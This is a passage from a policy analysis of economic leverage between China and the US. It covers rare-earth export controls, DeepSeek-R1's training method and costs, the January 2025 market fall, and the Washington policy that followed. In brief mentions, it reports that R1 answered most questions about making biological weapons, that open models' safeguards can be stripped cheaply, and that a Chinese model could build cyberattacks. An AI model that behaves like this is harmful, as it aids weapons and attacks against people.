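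Licensing also lets officials target the pressure by approving one company's order while delaying another's. Work by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger on the choice between coercing firms and coercing their government suggests that a firm may accept less than its government would, because it counts its own costs and ignores the wider value of its compliance to the coercing country. A firm waiting for a licence may also lobby its own government to settle the dispute. As long as it expects the licence to arrive, it has less reason to pay for a factory elsewhere.

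The drawback of slow licensing is that the target may not be able to tell coercion from the delays of an understaffed office. If it can't, it doesn't know what it would have to do to end the delays. Slow licensing works best as leverage when officials also make their demand clear, at least in private.

Suspending a control pauses the damage but doesn't remove the threat. The legal text remains, officials know how to apply it, and restoring it takes less time than writing a new one. T shrinks only if buyers use the pause to build stocks or find other suppliers. An expiry date on the suspension adds some pressure, because the two governments must bargain again before then. The same is true of a control that Washington suspends, so a truce can preserve both sides' leverage while goods flow normally.

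Leverage is hard to measure because, as Clayton and colleagues point out, targets comply with the strongest threats before anyone carries them out, so those threats never appear in trade statistics. The team therefore used language models to search earnings calls and analysts' reports for pressure that companies had discussed. Western firms mostly reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. Chinese firms responded to the semiconductor controls by spending more on research and development at home.

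### How using a threat wears it out

That Chinese response shows how making a threat can weaken it. In the 2025 model, firms that expect a cutoff move production home before it happens, while an offer of aid changes their plans much less. After annexing Crimea in 2014, Russia similarly developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

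In the invented example, suppose a first cutoff prompts buyers to open new plants, so that T falls from 12 months to 5. A second threat with the same p and c now carries an expected loss of 25, so the target refuses a demand it would have accepted before. Buyers can get this protection without replacing the whole supply. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) estimates that countries could gain much of their economic security with little overall fragmentation of trade, since a near-monopoly's power falls fastest when it first loses market share.

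A dominant supplier can gain by limiting its own demands if customers believe the limits will last, because they then have less reason to pay for alternatives. A truce that either side can end within months gives them little assurance of that.

Buyers also respond at different speeds along the supply chain. Klimek and colleagues studied trade in 168 product groups linked to rare earths between 2007 and 2023. Countries that relied heavily on imports of these products later tended to become stronger exporters of them, which would fit domestic production gradually replacing imports. But countries were less likely to develop export strength where inputs such as magnets carried a high risk of disruption passed on through several suppliers. These statistical associations don't prove that the risk held industries back, but they suggest that a threat to magnets may lose force more slowly than a threat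 to raw materials.

### The 2010 dispute with Japan

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China also claims. Japan detained the trawler's captain. Later that month traders reported that rare-earth shipments from China to Japan had stopped, and on 24 September Japan released the captain. Chinese officials denied ordering an embargo.

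Scholars disagree about whether China halted rare-earth shipments to Japan after the 2010 boat collision. Klimek and colleagues treat a brief halt as established. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in 2013 that Japanese port data showed no uniform fall in shipments after the collision. A separate measure complicates the question. In July 2010, before the collision, Beijing had announced a 40 percent cut in its annual export quota for all buyers, from nearly 50,000 tonnes to about 30,000.

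Even if officials did stop the shipments, it is unclear whether this won the captain's release. Beijing had openly demanded his release but had not publicly offered rare earths in exchange. It was also suspending high-level contacts and had detained four Japanese employees of a construction company. The captain went home within days of the first reports of a halt, too soon for a shortage to do much harm. Fear of a longer shortage may have influenced Tokyo, but releasing one man was also a small concession to end a dangerous quarrel. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a rare-earth threat could make a government give up a policy it valued highly.

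Scholars also disagree about what followed. Eugene Gholz, another political scientist, argued in 2014 that markets had quickly eroded China's advantage, as manufacturers used less of the metals, smugglers evaded the quotas and mines opened elsewhere. Klimek and colleagues are less encouraged. California's Mountain Pass mine, which resumed operations in 2017, supplied about 15 percent of the world's rare-earth oxide by 2020, but most of its concentrate went to China for processing. They also find that systemic trade risk, their measure of exposure to disruption through direct and indirect suppliers, rose in every group of countries between 2007 and 2023. Gholz has a good case that buyers recovered quickly from the shock, but the recovery left most of the refining in China, so Beijing could make the threat again fifteen years later.

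## What DeepSeek-R1 showed and why markets fell

On 27 January 2025, as investors reacted to DeepSeek-R1, Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any American company before it. Nobody disputes that loss, whereas scholars do dispute whether Beijing used rare earths to press a demand in 2010. Whether anyone in Beijing intended the loss is a separate question, and answering it requires knowing what the model was, what it cost and how American investors came to notice it.

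### A model that learned from checkable answers

DeepSeek, an affiliate of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, built R1 on V3, a model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). This design reduces the computation needed to train and run the model.

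R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers often taught this skill with solutions that people had worked out by hand. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, trained without such solutions. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a reward. The training problems had answers that a program could check, such as math problems with a single numerical answer or code that had to pass tests.

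R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt earned one reward for a correct answer and another for following the required layout. The training program then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and ignore the reward for layout. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt's reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that problem. Comparing attempts also saves computation, because the usual method trains a second model of similar size to estimate how well the first is doing.

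On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. But its answers also mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added some conventional training, including about 800,000 examples of good answers, and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

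DeepSeek compared R1 with o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek used the scores OpenAI reported for o1 because the model was hard to access from mainland China.

| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
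| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 on tasks where a program can check the answer but trailed it badly on factual recall. DeepSeek accepts that its training method depends on a reliable checker, which tasks such as writing don't have. It even left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because it could not easily tell whether a proof was right. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, Nature, September 2025), describes the same method.

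### What the $5.6 million paid for

The cost that alarmed investors was V3's, and DeepSeek had published it a month before the market fell. Each trillion tokens of training text took 180,000 hours of work by an H800, the Nvidia chip designed to comply with the 2022 export controls. V3's 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took 2.664 million chip-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer inputs took another 119,000, and the final stage of training took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed a rental price:

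2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

This is the cost of renting chips for one successful training run. The technical report states that it leaves out earlier research and trial runs. The figure also leaves out salaries and whatever DeepSeek paid for the 2,048 chips in its cluster.

DeepSeek first disclosed R1's own training cost in the Nature paper, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price. That total excludes early experiments with a smaller model on A100 chips. Training for reasoning added only about 5 percent to the cost of V3, so nearly all the computation behind R1 went into an ordinary base model.

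Outside evidence suggests that DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard training-cost formulas to V3 and gets about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported figure. This estimate suggests that DeepSeek trained V3 efficiently, but within the usual relationship between computation and model size. Even so, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 11 times as many chip-hours (30.84 million) on better chips and performed no better than V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

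*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank, makes the usual dollar comparison between DeepSeek's figure and estimates from Stanford's AI Index. Stanford estimated that computation cost about $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. GPT-4 came out almost two years before V3, so some of that gap reflects progress that every developer shared.

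Estimates of the whole V3 project's cost run from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Those estimates are compatible with a final training run costing $5.6 million, but headlines wrongly compared the cost of that run with American companies' entire AI budgets. V3 may also have benefited from other companies' spending, since DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models among the web pages it had collected for training, though it says it added no synthetic text of its own.

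Investors had firmer evidence about the cost of running R1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. Because R1's weights were public, any company with suitable chips could also offer the model and learn what it cost to run.

### From release to sell-off

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January, when American stock markets were closed for a holiday. Markets reacted little over the next four trading days. Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) noted that V3, with its low training cost, had been available for more than a month. Almost all of the technical information was already public when prices fell.

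Public attention grew over the following weekend. On 24 January Jeffrey Emanuel, a blogger in Brooklyn, published a 12,000-word argument for betting against Nvidia. He saw 35 people read it the next day. Then two well-known technology investors shared it with their combined 4.4 million followers, according to a MarketWatch account summarised in Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*. On Sunday DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

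When trading resumed on Monday 27 January, Nvidia fell 17 percent and lost $589 billion in market value. The S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent and the Nasdaq 100 about 3 percent. Broadcom, another chip designer, fell 17.4 percent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Shock in the U.S. Stock Market Over China's Low-Cost, High-Quality AI Development*. Power companies that expected to supply data centres also fell. But Meta, a major buyer of Nvidia's chips, gained 1.9 percent, and Amazon edged up. On Tuesday Nvidia recovered part of its loss.

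Taboga attributes the delay to the time early adoption figures and outside analyses took to circulate. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary paper from Singapore Management University, finds that American searches for DeepSeek climbed steadily after the release and peaked on 28 January. The app ranking and Emanuel's post reached investors over the same weekend, so their effects are hard to separate. Emanuel's case against Nvidia also went well beyond DeepSeek, and some investors may have sold because of his other arguments.

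Researchers studying R1's effect on share prices have had to choose which date to use. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists the release on 20 January 2025 and its "market recognition" on 27 January as separate events. Across 29 releases of leading models, the study finds that shares in companies more exposed to AI usually did better than others, so the fall in AI shares after R1 was unusual.

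### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

Investors who sold reasoned that if a company could train and run a leading model with far fewer chips, American technology companies would need fewer chips, fewer data centres and less electricity than they had planned for. Investors had priced Nvidia's shares for years of rapid growth, so even a modest cut in expected purchases would justify a large fall.

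Much of Wall Street thought the market had overreacted, Confino (2025) reported the next day in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*. The main objection was that lower costs would increase use. If DeepSeek's methods cut the computation per task to a tenth, total demand for computation would fall only if people gave AI less than ten times as many tasks. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when greater efficiency raises total demand, after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Developers could also spend the savings on larger models. DeepSeek itself wanted more advanced chips. Its chief executive had said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

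Demand kept growing after the sell-off. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 7.49 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026. A year after the sell-off, Nvidia's shares had gained 58 percent, and analysts expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to invest about $475 billion in 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the market's response a "massive overreaction".

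These figures refute the forecast that chip purchases would shrink, but they don't show that DeepSeek caused the growth. Reasoning models and AI agents use many more tokens per task than the chatbots of 2024, and American companies were already developing both. Demand might have grown as fast without R1.

Zhao's event study supports the narrower claim that investors expected cheap open models to help the companies that use AI. It compares American firms that often discussed generative AI on earnings calls in 2023 and 2024 with firms that seldom did, leaving out AI developers and their hardware suppliers. From 21 to 28 January, the first group gained about 1.2 percent relative to the second, worth roughly $200 billion across 733 firms, and the gain had not reversed a month later. It was larger among firms that were short of money or had secrets to protect, as one would expect if these firms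 valued a free model they could run on their own computers. AI developers and their suppliers lost 4.6 percent over the same days.

Donald Trump's inauguration also fell on 20 January, and his plans could have moved the same shares. Zhao checked for this by sorting firms by how often they had mentioned tariffs or the election, and found no similar effect. The timing still leaves some doubt, but the pattern fits investors expecting profits to shift from companies that sell AI and its hardware to companies that use it.

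### Kimi K3 and a different kind of fall

The next Chinese release to shake markets on a similar scale came in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that ranked third on a widely used index of AI performance. Taboga compares the two episodes.

| Change in price | R1, 24 to 27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15 to 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
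| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | no data | −35.1% |

The American indices fell by almost the same amount, but the losses fell on different companies. Moonshot had not claimed that its model was unusually cheap to train, and it charged $15 per million output tokens, about half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so investors had little reason to expect lower demand for chips. They had more reason to worry about companies that sold similar models and had few other businesses. Two of Moonshot's Chinese rivals lost the most, while Alibaba and Tencent, which develop models but earn most of their money elsewhere, lost little.

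Taboga warns against attributing either set of figures to a model release. Both periods were during earnings season, and in July 2026 chip shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. The similar falls in the indices may be a coincidence. The split between Nvidia and Zhipu is harder to dismiss as one, since it matches what investors learned about costs and competition from each release.

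Within days of releasing K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them all. American chip controls can therefore still hurt companies like Moonshot, even after they publish a leading model.

### Whether Beijing planned it

The Chinese government favours open models. Jin and colleagues trace official support for open and collaborative technology back to the 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 made open source part of national digital policy, and in 2026 Xi publicly called for more open-source development. Beijing had good reason to welcome R1, because Chinese companies can run and adapt an open model without depending on an American supplier.

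General encouragement is weak evidence of a planned release, though, and commercial pressures also favoured open models. Jin and colleagues measured how often developers copied public software projects for language models to build on them. Around major American policy moves, copying rose by 0.143 copies a week per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among Americans. The comparison can't separate the effect of government encouragement from that of developers' own worries about losing access to American technology, but those worries alone would give them a reason to favour open models.

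The order of events is stronger evidence against a planned attack on American markets. V3 had already combined strong performance with the famous $5.6 million figure, and it caused no comparable sell-off in December, so anyone in Beijing hoping for a crash would have had little reason to expect one from R1 a few weeks later. The fall also resulted from Americans' own actions, including downloading the app, sharing Emanuel's post and selling Nvidia. Inauguration day was a poor day for moving American share prices because the markets were closed and the press was busy in Washington, though the timing might have embarrassed a new president.

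Even proof that officials chose R1's release date would not make the model a source of leverage, because Beijing could not offer to withdraw it in return for concessions. No government can recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded.

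## What DeepSeek changed in Washington

R1 could change what American officials believed and did, even though Beijing could not use it as a bargaining chip. Members of both parties cited the model within days of the market fall, mostly to argue for policies they already favoured. Donald Trump had made his biggest AI decisions of that month before investors noticed DeepSeek. R1 had a clearer effect on smaller matters, such as which AI models government employees could use. It may also have contributed to the April 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip.

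### Decisions that came before the market fall

Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Republican Party had promised to repeal it in its July 2024 platform, so the decision was not a response to R1. On 21 January Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and several partners to invest $500 billion in American data centres. Two days later he signed a new order on keeping America's "global AI dominance". Washington had been tightening its chip controls since 2022, and Trump ordered a review of the export control system on his first day in office.

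On 27 January, with technology shares falling, Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries" (Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*). He also welcomed cheaper AI because companies would not have to spend as much. David Sacks, his AI adviser, argued that R1 vindicated Trump's decision a week earlier to repeal Biden's order. Sacks thought the order had held American companies back when China had no similar rules, but Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for its AI companies.

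Many commentators compared R1 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and light regulation, made the same comparison in *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 1* and argued that the United States would have to adjust its policies to a more formidable China. Congress created NASA and a large programme of federal aid for education within a year of Sputnik, but it passed nothing on that scale in the year after R1.

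### Opposite lessons about chip controls

Two days after the market fall, the leaders of the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to Michael Waltz, Trump's national security adviser. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, argued that R1 had not shown the chip controls to be useless. They noted that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had complained about chip bans, and that the company had relied on the H800, which the 2022 rules allowed. They concluded that Washington needed to update its rules more often, and asked for restrictions on the H20 and a licence requirement for exports to countries such as Singapore, through which chips might reach China.

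Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar case in an essay that month. He expected frontier developers to need millions of chips within a few years, so he thought the controls would matter more over time, however efficiently DeepSeek used its chips.

Critics thought Chinese engineers had learned to manage without the best chips because of Washington's export controls. "Export controls gave [China] the energy to go build something of their own," Jensen Huang said, as quoted in Consensus Drift's *Does the Trump Administration's H20 Decision Hold Water?*. The work of Jin and colleagues offers some support for this view. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers put relatively more effort into methods that save computation, such as compressing models. But this does not mean that Chinese developers did better than they would have with all the chips they wanted.

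R1 is weak evidence for either lesson. BIS did not restrict the H800 until October 2023, so the model is a poor guide to what DeepSeek could have built under an effective ban. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 percent and might need another year or two to have their full effect. Supporters could also have cited a poor model as proof that the controls worked and a good one as a reason to tighten them.

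The gap between the two countries' best models over several years is a fairer test. In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood told the Select Committee that Chinese AI was generally considered about seven months behind. He thought Chinese companies owed much of their success to a state-backed campaign to steal American technology. If he is right, the gap reflects American cybersecurity as well as China's supply of chips.

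The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) introduced its investigators' findings on 16 April, including an accusation that DeepSeek passed Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party. The investigators also believed that DeepSeek used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that Washington had since restricted, according to HSToday. They recommended strengthening export controls but also preparing for them to fail, CyberScoop reported.

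### Bans on government use

The clearest policy response to R1 was action against DeepSeek itself. The company stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, which made its app an easy target. Texas banned the app from state government devices on 31 January 2025. In February, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a bill to remove it from federal devices. Senator Josh Hawley had already proposed a much broader ban on importing AI technology from China or exporting it there.

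Congress had passed neither bill by the end of 2025, but in that December's defence act it told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. Hardly anyone in Washington would have thought to ban DeepSeek by name before Americans began downloading its app, so R1 clearly caused these measures. They disrupted little government work because few offices depended on the product.

### The April 2025 restriction on the H20

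The licence requirement for the H20 is a better test of R1's influence, because it cost Nvidia billions of dollars and the government had reasons for it besides DeepSeek. Biden's officials had not restricted the chip. The new administration began discussing restrictions as early as January, according to Consensus Drift, and the committee's letter that month linked its request directly to R1.

R1 also gave officials a technical reason to reconsider the H20. BIS had aimed its earlier limits mainly at training, whereas the H20 is best at running finished models. Reasoning models such as R1 take a lot of computation to run because their answers are long. Developers also run them many times during reinforcement learning, so a chip that runs models well becomes more useful for training them too.

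The lawmakers' account of how DeepSeek used the H20 is less well supported. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote that DeepSeek's model had used the chip extensively, but the company reported training both V3 and R1 on H800s. The research firm SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek and its parent had ordered many H20s and used them to train as well as run models. The lawmakers and the company could both be right if DeepSeek used H20s mainly to serve customers or to develop later models. In July, Moolenaar was still calling H20-class chips instrumental to R1, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025).

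For several days in April, the White House seemed to have dropped the idea of restricting Nvidia's H20 chip. OPB's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's H20 chip crackdown* (2025) reported on 9 April that officials had shelved the restriction after Huang attended a Friday dinner at Mar-a-Lago. Two people told reporters that until then Washington had expected the trade war to bring tight controls on the chip. But Nvidia later told investors that on the same day, 9 April, the government had informed it that the H20 would need a licence.

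The government's stated reason was the risk that buyers would put the chips in a Chinese supercomputer. The government applied the requirement to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips, both of which are useful for supercomputers and for running reasoning models. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion. The requirement also covered AMD's MI308, a competing chip that DeepSeek is not known to have helped popularize. The committee published its DeepSeek findings a week after the government notified Nvidia, so the finished report cannot have prompted the decision.

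R1 probably helped put H20 export restrictions on the agenda. It is less likely to explain why Washington acted in April, since Trump was raising tariffs on China that week and Beijing had just begun requiring licenses for rare-earth exports. Officials may have wanted another way to apply pressure, or felt free to impose a rule they already supported once relations were bad. Only internal White House and Commerce Department records could show how much each motive mattered.

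Washington's decision in July to license the chip also suggests that fear of DeepSeek had limited influence, because the company was no less capable by then. Moolenaar kept trying to use that fear. In a January 2026 letter from the House Select Committee on China, he cited documents that he said showed Nvidia giving DeepSeek extensive technical support. He wanted the new H200 rule strictly enforced, even if that stopped H200 exports to China completely.

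### The AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public for advice on a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI and Anthropic both cited DeepSeek in their replies the following month, but to support different requests. OpenAI told the government that DeepSeek showed America's lead was narrow and shrinking. It asked for federal protection from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation, and for freedom to train models on copyrighted work.

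Anthropic wanted the government to test powerful models for national security risks. It reported that R1 had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the harmful purpose was obvious. It also asked Washington to restrict the H20. Whatever their security concerns, both companies also had a commercial interest in how officials treated a cheaper Chinese competitor.

The administration published the plan, titled *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025, nine days after Nvidia said it would get its H20 licences. Officials promised to encourage American open-weight models and to look for ways to check where exported AI chips end up. They also told the Commerce Department to evaluate Chinese models for political bias and censorship. The department published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek that September.

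R1's greatest influence in Washington was probably on support for open models, because it had shown that developers around the world would adopt a good free model from China. Officials were building on earlier policy, though, since Biden's Commerce Department had recommended in July 2024 against restricting open weights. The American companies OpenAI and xAI also released open models in the summer of 2025, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited China as a reason, according to Fortune (2025).

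### The race argument and AI regulation

Some critics believe the race narrative, the view that the US and China are in an AI contest one side must win, has harmed AI safety more than any Chinese model has. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025) describes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules because they expect a faster AI industry to make them more secure.

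Abiri argues that giving up AI regulation to stay ahead of a rival makes sense only if the leading country can keep its lead, regulation slows its companies substantially, and racing ahead without safeguards makes it safer overall. He rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, so he thinks a country would give up lasting protection for a lead of a few months. He also expects unregulated AI to make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier, and eventually to produce systems that nobody can control.

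Supporters of the race could see the shrinking gap as a reason to move faster, or to tighten chip controls to make the next lead last longer. Much of the research Abiri cites on regulation and innovation also concerns environmental rules, and AI safety rules may work differently. His argument about security is harder to answer, because a country can win the race and still be harmed by a dangerous system it built in a hurry.

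R Street argues that technological strength supports military power and helps a country spread its values. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and accused authoritarian governments of using AI for surveillance and propaganda. Both arguments assume that the countries want roughly the same thing from AI. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution disputed this at the congressional hearing where Mahmood appeared. He testified that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to practical use and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. However, Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI, so Chinese companies may be more interested in pursuing it than their government is.

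The narrative predates R1 by years. A national commission on AI concluded in 2021 that America was unprepared to compete, and Abiri dates the argument for sacrificing regulation to 2022. To measure R1's effect, researchers would need to count how often lawmakers cited China when opposing AI rules before and after January 2025, then check whether any change affected their votes. The speeches, company filings and legal documents Abiri uses show that the argument was common, but they cannot isolate R1's effect.

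The fight over state AI laws is a rough test of how much the race with China swayed Congress. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Later that month the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that America might otherwise lose to China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Less than six months after the DeepSeek panic, worries about child safety and states' rights had divided even Republican senators, despite the argument about the race. Trump tried again in December with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

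By 2026 officials who had favoured light regulation were considering much stronger domestic measures. The White House proposed a system for vetting AI models, which left some companies wishing for Biden's approach, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before.

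Little of this had become law. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax" in early September, but on 29 September he signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of the leading AI companies. Washington still wanted some control over AI despite the race narrative. That narrative may have helped delay binding rules, but the companies' lobbying and ordinary disagreement in Congress could have caused the same delay.

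### Chinese models inside American companies

In early 2025, Washington worried about an app that sent data to China. By late 2026, its main concern was Chinese models that American companies ran on computers they owned or rented in the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee investigated for seven months and published their findings on 20 November.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb used customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help with its exchanges with guests and hosts, about 80,000 a day. It also reports that the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, because the models were free to download. Cursor, a popular programming tool, built one of its own models on a version of Moonshot's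 Kimi.

In October 2026 the three most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). OpenRouter's customers are not a representative sample of American business, and Airbnb said it ran overwhelmingly on American models. Public records may also miss much of American companies' use of Chinese models. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies often discussed Chinese models in their papers, but American patents hardly ever mentioned them. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies' lawyers prefer not to disclose the connection.

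The committees accepted that running a model in the United States removes most of the risk of sending data to China, but they had other objections. A model might behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and anyone can remove the safeguards from a powerful open model for a few thousand dollars. In September an American developer reported that the newest model from China's Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. An attacker who breached several South Korean banks that autumn reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

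The committees also accused Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions over this in July, but by November the government had not punished any Chinese AI company for it. A federal website had even used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees made 12 recommendations. One was a national effort to build American open-weight models, since companies chose Chinese ones largely for price and flexibility. Williams (2026) suggested in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's bet on frontier models might be losing ground to cheaper open ones. The committees also wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and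 to create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described another bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

The administration was considering a milder measure. Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. They hoped publicity would discourage companies from using the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. As of late November, they had not decided whether to go ahead.

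That caution comes closer than anything else in American policy on Chinese models to showing Beijing's leverage. China had threatened to retaliate against American technology curbs, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), so officials had reason to expect a response. But they also worried about American companies that wanted to keep using cheap models, and a disclosure rule suited an administration that disliked regulation. Nobody has shown that they gave up a stricter rule because of a Chinese threat.

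Beijing might eventually try to use the models themselves as leverage. It has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A threat to cut off models would be much weaker than a threat to cut off magnets. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded Chinese model could take six months, but the company could keep running its existing copy in the meantime.

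## What the rare-earth controls could stop

In May 2025 Ford closed the Chicago plant that makes its Explorer for a week because it was short of rare earths, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had started requiring export licences only the month before. Carmakers were the first to stop work, but the licences also covered materials that aircraft and chip manufacturers use. A second set of rules, published in October, mentioned advanced chips and AI by name.

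### What needed a licence from April 2025

MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) took effect on 4 April, the day it came out. It covered samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Exporters needed a licence for the metals, various alloys, oxides and other compounds, and for sputtering targets, which are metal plates or tubes that manufacturers use to deposit very thin films. They also needed a licence for samarium-cobalt magnets and for neodymium magnets that contain dysprosium or terbium. The requirement applied to exports to every country, not only the United States.

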